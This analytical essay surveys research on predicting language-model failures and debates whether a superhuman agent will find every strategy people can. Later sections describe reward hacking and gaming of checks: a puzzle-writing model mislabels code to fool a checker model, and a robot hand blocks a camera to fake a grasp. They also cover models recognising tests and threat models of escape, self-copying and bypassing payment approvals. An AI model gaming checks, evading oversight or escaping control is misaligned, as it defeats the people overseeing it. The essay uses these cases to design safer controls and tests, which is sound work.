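Most people judge a model by trying it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how seeing a model's answer to one question changes what people expect of it on another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these responses on questions from 79 tasks.

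For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change anyone's estimate for the other. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs where it would. On new pairs, BERT achieved an AUC of 0.81, meaning it had an 81% chance of ranking a random pair that changes people's estimates above a random pair that does not. Guessing would give 50%. People generalize consistently enough for a program to predict which pairs will change their estimates.

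Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with the actual answers of eight models, including GPT-4. Let y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and let b be the person's estimate of the chance that it will. The score for each pair is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

and the researchers divide the average by the highest possible average. The weight α expresses how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to pass up a right one. Someone with this weight should use the model only if its chance of being right is at least α/(1 + α).

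At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.57. At a threshold of 99% it had the worst, 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the largest models can give people false confidence, but the gap at 99% is small and all eight models did badly. At that threshold the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers, so these figures imply that people gave every model roughly a 60% chance of being right on questions that it got wrong.

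That may understate people's ability, because the researchers drew these pairs at random and estimated people's beliefs with BERT instead of asking them. In most random pairs, the first answer gives people little information about the second question. In other examples, an answer that seemed relevant misled people. For instance, the model Llama-2 correctly tracked soccer players as they swapped positions, then failed a problem with almost the same wording.

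Failures like this can make a more capable model less useful in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Someone who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all of mathematics. They will then get more wrong answers than someone who uses the weaker model only for arithmetic.

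A model's knowledge of a subject is also a poor guide to whether it can predict facts about people or cases. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that a model's accuracy varied greatly between tasks from the same dataset, and that its subject expertise did not explain the differences. A company that finds a model good at predicting one answer on a customer survey therefore has to test it on the other answers too.

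### Do models fail where people expect difficulty?

People can also judge a question by how hard it looks. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting data. They asked people how likely an average person was to fail various questions, and used the answers to rate the difficulty of all the questions on one scale.

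Nearly all the models made more errors on questions that people expected to be harder, so people do have a rough idea of where models fail. But the models were seldom reliable even on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and a model that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail at "Add 3913 and 92". GPT-4 came closest to having a range of difficulty without errors in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

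In a second experiment, participants judged whether models' answers were correct. They often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could recognize as hard. Errors by the models and by the people checking them were rare enough for safe use only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Checking an anagram takes little skill, because one only has to know the word and compare the letters. Training had also made errors harder to notice, since early models often produced text that did not answer the question, whereas later ones gave plausible wrong answers.

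Most participants were not experts, and the most capable model tested was GPT-4. An addendum by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gives dozens of examples of similar failures in models from 2024, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But hand-picked examples don't show how often a model fails, and current models make far fewer errors on questions like these.

More recent research still finds that people and models have trouble with the same problems. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares them on 160 problems about finding the best explanation. People answered 84.6% correctly on problems that at least three-quarters of the models got right, but only 48.7% on problems that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong. People who find such a problem confusing have good reason to expect a model to fail too. But they usually cannot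 correct the model, because their own answers to these problems are no better than guesses.

People and models also make some of the same mistakes. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), both could say when soup would get warmer, but often failed to say that soup standing on a table would get colder. Many language models made similar errors, so a researcher who has studied one model can often predict what another will get wrong. An ordinary user who makes the same mistake as the model will not notice it.

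Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but reading it may not help people much in predicting errors. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested whether 80 people could tell which parts of such a text actually depended on which others. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 50%. People with technical training or more experience of AI did no better. The text may still help someone spot a false statement or an arithmetic mistake, but these readers could not use it to work out how the model had reached its answer.

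### When people know better but follow the AI

People may accept a model's wrong answer to a question they could have answered correctly themselves. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues studied 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, the consultants who used it finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work.

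The researchers also designed a business problem that GPT-4 would get wrong. *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, a One Useful Thing post by one of the researchers, reports that 84% of consultants working without AI solved it, compared with only 60% to 70% of those using AI. According to MIT Sloan, it was not obvious even to these highly skilled workers which tasks were beyond the model's abilities.

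Most of these consultants could find a better answer to this problem than GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 was not instrumentally efficient relative to them on it. The researchers could predict its failure, but many consultants who saw its convincing answer did not recognize the error. The problem does not show how common such cases are, because the researchers designed it to defeat the model and found that difficult to do.

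### Training a program to predict failure

A program called an assessor can learn to predict a particular AI system's failures from far more examples than any user will see. It learns from questions on which researchers have already tested the system, then estimates the chance that the system will answer a new question correctly, without being given the system's answer.

In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) use two self-driving cars to explain why predictable failures matter. One always detects pedestrians in daylight but often misses them at night. The other is better overall but fails at random. The first car is safer because its driver knows when to take over. Their benchmark therefore scores a language model together with an assessor that predicts the model's failures. It measures how many questions the pair can accept while keeping the error rate on those questions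 below a limit such as 5%. By this measure, a model that is right half the time can beat one that is right two-thirds of the time, if its assessor is accurate enough.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, build an assessor that people can understand. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, mostly from 0 to 5 or more, for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. A further rating describes how hard the answer is to guess. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands more than the system's ability on the second scale.

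To make exact predictions, the researchers trained a statistical model for each of 15 language models, using 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. They measured how well each statistical model ranked successes above failures, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as before.

| Questions used for the test | Average AUC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
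| Entirely new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Entirely new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

These averages give more weight to the stronger language models. An alternative assessor, a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions, did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones. Training it took 300 hours for each language model assessed, compared with four seconds for the main assessor. On new benchmarks, the predictions got worse mainly for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, so it is uncertain how accurate the predictions would be for 2026 models.

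Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* describes the result as about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and a large LLaMA model, but the paper's figures for these models, 0.88 and 0.87, are AUCs rather than accuracies. The model o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success for it would be 84% accurate but have an AUC of 0.5.

Assessors seem to predict failures better than people do. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than guessing. This result probably differs from the finding that expected difficulty predicts errors because it is much easier to see that a 90-digit sum is harder than a two-digit one than to choose between questions of similar difficulty. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite work by Schellaert and others in which assessors predicted success on more than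 100 tasks better than the models' own confidence did. These studies used different questions and models, so they support only a rough ranking.

Human judgment may still predict a model's errors better than the model's own confidence does. *SciPredict* (2026) had models predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were more accurate on predictions that human experts rated as easier or more feasible, but the models' high confidence did not indicate that a prediction was right.

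If an assessor predicts a model's success better than the model's own confidence does, that is evidence that the model is not epistemically efficient about its own success, relative to anyone who has the assessor. The developers could remove this gap by giving the model the assessor's estimates. The model's answers would stay the same, but it could decline questions it was likely to get wrong.

### Errors with a known direction

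A model can underestimate or overestimate its abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) places models on a scale from diffidence, which may lead them to withhold correct answers, to overextension, which leads them to answer confidently beyond what they know. When researchers ask models to predict their own success, they err mostly toward overconfidence.

Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model tested was overconfident about whether it would succeed at a task. Most still did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models did improve. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found overconfidence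 on tasks that require a series of actions with software tools, and ruled out models' preference for their own work as the explanation.

An observer who knows this can lower a model's estimate of its own success without knowing anything about the task. In Barkan's tests, models made roughly rational decisions about which tasks to attempt, given their estimates, but they decided poorly because the estimates were too high. After experiencing failures, some models became less overconfident and decided much better, while others did not. This partly supports the commenter who expected a capable agent to correct its overconfidence after a few bad experiences, although current models don't reliably do so.

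Rewording the request can make models less overoptimistic about their own performance. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to assess themselves in several ways on 38 tasks. Estimates based on how much effort a task would take were less overoptimistic than stated confidence, and they were similar across models of different sizes.

The direction of the bias depends on the domain. A model may be too sure that it can fix a program and yet give probabilities too close to 50% when it forecasts news events, as *AIA Forecaster* reports. Lowering all its probabilities, or raising them all, would make some of them worse.

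A model's errors can also be predictable if it tends to agree with its user, because an observer who knows the user's opinion can predict which way the answer will lean. One can test for this by asking the same question twice, with the user favoring a different side each time. A small shift toward the user's side may be reasonable if the user knows something about the subject, but the answer should not shift at all if the user's opinion was chosen by a coin toss.

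Sensitivity to wording often reveals an error without revealing its direction. If a model answers "yes" to one phrasing of a question and "no" to another that means the same, one of the answers must be wrong, but an observer can't tell which from the disagreement alone. In a 2024 study, Zhou and colleagues tried 15 natural phrasings for each kind of task and found that models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive to phrasing than earlier ones, though some variation remained at every level of difficulty. Observers can predict the direction of these errors only if they know which phrasing leads to which mistake. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* suggests that people can sometimes learn this, since changes in the framing of a problem led to similar errors in many models.

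### Splitting error into bias and variance

A language model may also give different answers to the same question in the same words, because it chooses its words partly at random. This makes it possible to separate consistent errors from erratic ones. For numerical estimates,

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the difference between a model's average answer and the truth, and variance is the average squared distance of its answers from their own average. Suppose the truth is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared bias of 100 and a variance of zero. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has a bias of zero and a variance of 100. Both have the same average squared error, but someone who knows how each model errs can correct the first by subtracting 10, while correcting the second requires averaging several answers.

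In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied versions of this formula to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They gave the models science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each. They then calculated the share of total error that came from variance, which they call "error-incoherence". This term refers to variation between attempts, which is different from violating the coherence requirements of expected-utility theory.

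The share of variance rose with the length of the models' reasoning and with the number of actions they took. This could partly be because hard questions require longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had a clearly higher share of variance than the shorter half, although their accuracy was similar. Differences between questions therefore can't be the whole explanation. The comparison does not show that longer reasoning causes the variance, however, because confusion may make a model reason for longer.

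Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of every kind. As the models grew, the share of error from variance fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they may have learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

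Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when the variance itself is smaller. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 10, and a large one has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 6. The share of error from variance rises from 25% to 60%, even though the large model is more accurate and more consistent.

Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They think the training objectives in their experiments were not seriously wrong, but they acknowledge that if developers reward a model for the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate its errors as it gets better at pursuing its reward. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones carry out much longer tasks.

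### Why erratic errors are not a sign of efficiency

If a larger part of the remaining error comes from variance, people will find it harder to predict how a model will go wrong. This could make the model look efficient when it is merely erratic. If a program picks one of four answers at random, nobody can predict which wrong answer it will give, but a person who knows the right answer can easily do better, so the program is not instrumentally efficient.

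Random errors can have a predictable direction once an observer sees the estimate. Suppose the temperature in a certain month is normally distributed, with an average of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 5. A forecaster's error is random and also normally distributed, with an average of zero and the same standard deviation. Before the forecast, nobody can tell whether it will be too high. But if the forecast is 30 degrees, the best estimate is only 25, because a forecast that high is probably too high. Anyone who knows the usual temperatures can therefore improve on the forecast. A forecaster who used the same information well would already have made this correction.

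A consistent error is an inefficiency relative to an observer only if the observer can correct it. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a difficult chemistry question has high bias in the statistical sense, but an observer cannot correct the answer without knowing some chemistry or recognizing a pattern in the model's errors.

When a model's errors vary, an observer can often improve on its answer by asking again and averaging the results. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. A single answer is therefore not efficient relative to someone who can ask several times, even if that person knows nothing about science. Developers can build the averaging into the system, but this works poorly for an agent that acts in the world, because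 an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file usually can't return to the same starting point and try again.

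## Should one assume that a superhuman agent finds every strategy people can find?

People planning for an AI more capable than any that exists cannot test it, so they have to assume something about which strategies it will find. Yudkowsky's rule is to assume that it will find at least every strategy people can think of for getting more of what it wants. He uses the rule mainly to reject predictions that an AI will do X because X serves its goals, when someone can already see an option that serves those goals better.

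### Would a paperclip maximizer trade with people?

Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* applies the rule to the hope that an AI with no concern for people would keep them alive as trading partners. This hope rests on the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, by which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Suppose a machine can make either 1,000 paperclips or 100 coils of wire in an hour, while a person can make one of either. To make a coil, the machine must give up making ten paperclips and the person only one. If the machine trades five paperclips for one of the person's coils, it ends up five paperclips better off than if it had made the coil itself, and the person ends up four better off than if they had made a paperclip instead.

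But this calculation compares trading with leaving the person alone. The person also uses land, energy and materials. If the machine could turn these into a second machine, it would gain 1,000 paperclips an hour instead of five. Ricardo's principle assumes that who exists and what each party owns are fixed, but a sufficiently powerful agent could change both.

Someone might argue that a paperclip maximizer should keep people around because their varied experience could lead to useful suggestions. According to Arbital, the agent would get more paperclips by recording everyone's brain and simulating a much wider variety of minds. Yudkowsky thinks such arguments tempt us because we treat the agent like a boss we are asking for a raise. We look for reasons our favorite option would benefit the boss, and we don't look for better uses of the money. The agent isn't trying to justify keeping people,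 so it keeps searching until it finds the better option. Biologists made a similar mistake before the 1960s, often arguing that natural selection would lead animals to limit their own breeding to spare their environment.

The rule defeats this argument for cooperation, but it doesn't show that the agent will refuse to cooperate. Suppose people would switch the machine off if it tried to replace them and failed. A failed attempt would then end its own production of about 1,000 paperclips an hour, so it should try only if it has at least an even chance of success. A weak agent may do best by trading, so an observer who applies the rule has to consider what the agent could lose by choosing the supposedly better option.

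### Conceiving, finding and preferring a strategy

People who say "the agent will think of it too" often mean that the agent will use the strategy. That prediction is correct only if the agent can conceive of the strategy, finds or notices it in the time available, and prefers it to its other options after accounting for side effects and constraints.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested these claims separately. They gave language-model agents tasks on a computer and either put a complete solution in the agent's working folder, in a file called "solution", or added a command whose description promised one. They then counted how often the solution appeared in what the agent saw, and how often the agent opened or used it.

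| Tasks | Runs in which the solution appeared | Runs in which the agent used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (general command-line work) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks such as email) | over 90% | at most 6% |

When the researchers put the solution in the instructions, the agents used it and completed far more tasks, so they were able to understand the strategy. They also did not seem to have considered it and chosen their own approach instead. A language model that reviewed the runs found no case in which an agent avoided the solution out of suspicion, and the agents' written reasoning usually did not mention it. They had failed to notice that something on the screen mattered. Three attempts to train the agents out of this failure had no effect. The models tested were not among the strongest of 2026, so the percentages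 may be out of date, but the result shows that an agent can understand a strategy and still overlook it.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 incidents in which AI systems behaved in ways their developers had not expected. In one, the surprise came from a difference between the AI's preferences and the engineers'. Researchers trained a program to control the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor that confines plasma with magnetic coils. The program kept the plasma stable by using coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Engineers knew they could use these coils and chose not to. The program's reward did not penalize strain, so the program had no reason to avoid the coils, and the researchers had to remove them from its options.

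An observer who overlooks a side effect can also make the opposite mistake and expect an agent to take an option it has good reason to reject. So before applying Yudkowsky's rule, one has to check that the strategy is better by all of the agent's criteria, including any constraints its developers have trained into it.

### What agents have found and missed

In many of the incidents that Dharna and colleagues collected, a program found a strategy that its designers had not thought of. Agents learning to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II moved their units out of the area where the agents could control them. The game's own program then took over and fought well enough to earn the reward. In another experiment, people judged through a single camera whether a robot hand was grasping an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked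 like grasping. Most of these incidents happened before 2025, and researchers remember them because they were surprising, so they don't show how often such things happen.

Recent studies describe language-model agents that stop exploring too soon. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), models chose repeatedly between buttons with unknown payoffs. They settled on the best of the few they had tried and hardly tried any new ones after about ten steps. Larger models and written reasoning helped but did not solve the problem. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that language models did worse on every task tested than simple programs that try a range of options and then concentrate on the best one. When the task was to find the highest point of a hidden landscape, a model often settled on an early peak and spent most of its remaining tries next to it. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failures by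 Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a much stronger model. In 38 of them, the model settled on a poor strategy without testing alternatives, and in 13 it kept repeating an invalid action after being told it was invalid.

These findings are compatible, because the agents searched in different ways. The StarCraft agents and the robot hand learned from a great many trials, so they could find a loophole by chance and then repeat it because it was rewarded. The language models mostly had to find a strategy within one run, where every experiment used up part of a small budget. One should therefore be more willing to assume that an agent will find an obscure strategy if its training rewards that strategy than if the agent has to come up with it on its first attempt.

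Yudkowsky suggests a weaker assumption for a system that performs as well as exceptionally competent people in some domain, that it will probably see the strategies people see there. He thinks a system of ordinary human ability could miss one of them, but that one at the level of the best people is much less likely to. Even a system that will probably see each strategy can miss at least one when there are many. If it has a 90% chance of seeing each of five strategies, independently of the others, it will see all five only 59% of the time. The assumption also requires that the system's overall level reliably indicate how well it handles each particular case, and the uneven abilities of current models are a reason to doubt this.

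### How much does a safety argument need?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented on Arbital that the inefficiency of corporations hardly matters. His main objection is that efficiency would be enough for an AI to do many of the things people worry about, but almost none of them require it. A program that is very good at finding flaws in banking software could empty thousands of accounts even if it were worse than people at other tasks. He thinks that when an AI becomes better than people in every way, the only fundamental change is that it becomes harder for people to do anything useful.

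Yudkowsky agrees with part of this in his list of advanced abilities on Arbital. He writes that efficiency relative to human civilization is sufficient, though not necessary, for an AI to use any tactic people can think of, anticipate any tactic they have thought of, and find any alternative they can see to the reasoning they hope will lead it to cooperate.

In a comment on that list, Christiano complains that Yudkowsky alternates between treating the important agents as extremely powerful and attributing most of the difficulties to systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Such a system might be able to rewrite its own program, for example, but badly misjudge how people will react. He points out that Yudkowsky often calls a problem hard because the agent is not yet efficient, especially at predicting human behavior. Christiano would rather design controls that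 work across a wide range of abilities.

Christiano adds that assuming efficiency makes the safety problem easier. He is willing to assume, at least as a first step, that an AI is epistemically efficient relative to an average college graduate, and he traces many of his disagreements with Yudkowsky to this assumption. If a graduate can predict that the owner of a dirty dog would not want it put in the washing machine, so can this AI. Its designers can then use its understanding of people instead of listing everything it must not do, although they still have to get it to act on that understanding.

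Yudkowsky says that efficiency is plausible given enough cognitive power, but is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. He adds that it has understandable precedents in market prices and game-playing programs, and that it gives a short answer to people who say a highly capable AI will do something for a reason that a person could improve on. He also claims that an AI that is efficient in no domain is irrelevant, because it could not even play superhuman chess. This claim goes too far, since KataGo was superhuman at Go while making blunders that amateurs could have avoided.

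A little arithmetic shows how much stronger than necessary the assumption can be. Suppose people can think of twenty ways for an agent to break out of a computer network, all of which would work, and the agent has only a 20% chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, the chance that it finds at least one is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%.

The chance that it finds all twenty is practically zero, so this agent is far from efficient, yet it will almost certainly get out. So Christiano is right that a warning about such an agent should not assume it is efficient. Yudkowsky's short answer is still useful against anyone who feels safe because the agent might overlook one particular way out.

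### The enemy knows the system

Cryptographers make a similar assumption about their opponents. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon assumes that the enemy "knows the system being used", meaning every way in which the sender might encrypt a message and how likely the sender is to use each one, but not which key the sender picked. Shannon considers the objection that real code-breakers often know less, and replies that his assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because one must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. He compares this to game theory, where one assumes that an opponent finds out one's strategy.

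Shannon proved that some ciphers remain secure under this assumption. If there are at least as many keys as possible messages, the sender can encrypt so that the enemy learns nothing about a message's content from intercepting it, even with unlimited time to study it. People who try to contain an AI have no comparable proof. They also need a different assumption, because Shannon's is about information the enemy has been given, whereas Yudkowsky's rule is about the ideas an agent will have.

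Cryptographers make this assumption only about an enemy. A sender would be foolish to withhold the key from a friend just because an equally clever enemy could work out the message without it.

### When is the assumption cautious?

With AI, too, assuming that an agent will find every strategy people can find is cautious when a plan must work even if the agent finds them all, but reckless when the plan works only if the agent does.

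Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay suppliers but requires a manager's signature for any payment above $10,000. An accountant sees that the agent could avoid the signature by splitting an $18,000 payment in two. The company could prevent this by also limiting the total paid to each supplier in a day. The limit would cost $2,000 a year in delays, while unsigned payments would cost $100,000 a year if the agent began splitting payments. The limit is therefore worth having if the chance that the agent would split payments is more than 2%. The company can assume that it would, because if this assumption is wrong, the company wastes only $2,000 a year.

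Now suppose a chemical plant puts an agent in charge of a reactor and dismisses the night operator. Any operator would know to open a relief valve when the pressure rises, so the managers assume that the agent will too. There are ten such emergencies a year, and the agent fails to open the valve in 2% of them. The chance of at least one failure in a year is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

An operator who caught nine out of ten of the agent's failures would reduce this to about 2%. The managers should have assumed that the agent might miss something any operator would see and kept the operator until they had measured how often this happened.

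A plan may depend less obviously on an agent's competence. Suppose designers leave an agent able to copy itself to another computer because they expect any sensible agent to see that trying would set off an alarm and get it shut down. An agent that overlooks the alarm, as the agents in Engländer and colleagues' experiment overlooked the solutions, may try to copy itself anyway and do damage before anyone can stop it. For the same reason, people who guard only against an agent's best strategy may be unprepared for one that serves the agent less well.

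When one AI system checks another, designers need to assume that the system being checked will find the tricks people can find and that the checker will miss them. Dharna and colleagues describe a project in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another sorted them by the skills they required. The project rewarded variety, and the first model began adding comments that falsely described simple code as requiring advanced skills. The second model sorted the puzzles according to these comments, although a programmer reading the code would have noticed the mismatch. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code. They would have avoided the problem by making both assumptions from the start.

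Even when used cautiously, the assumption gives only a minimum set of strategies to expect, because an agent may also find ones that nobody has thought of. In one experiment in the collection, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a steady oscillating signal without the components normally needed. The algorithm produced a circuit that scored almost perfectly by acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The researchers would probably have missed this trick even if they had tried to block every one they could think of.

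### Why failure in a test is weak evidence

One can give an agent the opportunity to use a strategy and watch what it does, rather than assume that it will find the strategy. Even a single use shows that the agent can find it, but a failure to use it is much weaker evidence that the agent can't.

An agent may find a strategy only occasionally. In the AppWorld tasks, one of Engländer and colleagues' models used the solution in just 6.3% of single runs, but the chance that it would use it at least once in ten runs was 41.5%. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a new agent can find a certain strategy, and that if it can, it will do so about as often as this model. Ten runs without success should lower the tester's estimate only to

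0.585 / (0.585 + 1) ≈ 37%.

Longer tests help, but people may use a system far more often than anyone can test it. If an agent uses a dangerous strategy in 1% of runs, there is about a 5% chance that it won't use that strategy in any of 300 tests. In a million runs after release, it would use the strategy about 10,000 times.

Test conditions also matter. When Engländer and colleagues let one model reason for longer, its use of the solutions rose from 11% to 37% of runs on Terminal-Bench and from under 1% to 17% on the software repairs, but stayed near zero on AppWorld. Giving agents a special tool for editing files made them less likely to use the solutions they had seen, even though it helped them complete more tasks. A tester who allowed little reasoning or provided the wrong tools could have concluded that the model was unable to do something it did regularly under other conditions.

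A better searcher may also succeed where others have failed. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that play NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. One task was to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down, and earlier methods had often failed at it. A new agent, rewarded for what a language model judged to be progress, succeeded 40% of the time. It did this by staying on the first level and eating a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make every monster look like a different one at each step. When a monster next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle, the scoring program counted this as success. Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole, so their results did not reveal it. Similarly, KataGo's years of games against people did not reveal that it could lose to the cyclic attack.

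An agent may also behave differently during a test. In 2001, researchers studying the evolution of small self-copying programs tried to keep them from copying themselves faster by testing each mutant separately and discarding any that was faster than its parent. The programs sped up anyway, because they had evolved to recognize the test and stop copying during it. This required no understanding, since the test had removed every fast program that kept copying quickly during it. Language models can recognize tests more directly. When researchers hid a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents and asked Claude 3 Opus about it, the model found the sentence and wrote that someone might have put it there to test its attention.

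Testers can learn more by explaining the strategy to the agent and asking it to carry it out. If it succeeds, it failed earlier because it didn't find the strategy or didn't prefer it. More time, another prompt or further training could change either. If it fails even with ample time, many attempts and no reason to hide its ability, it probably can't use the strategy yet, though a later version may be able to.
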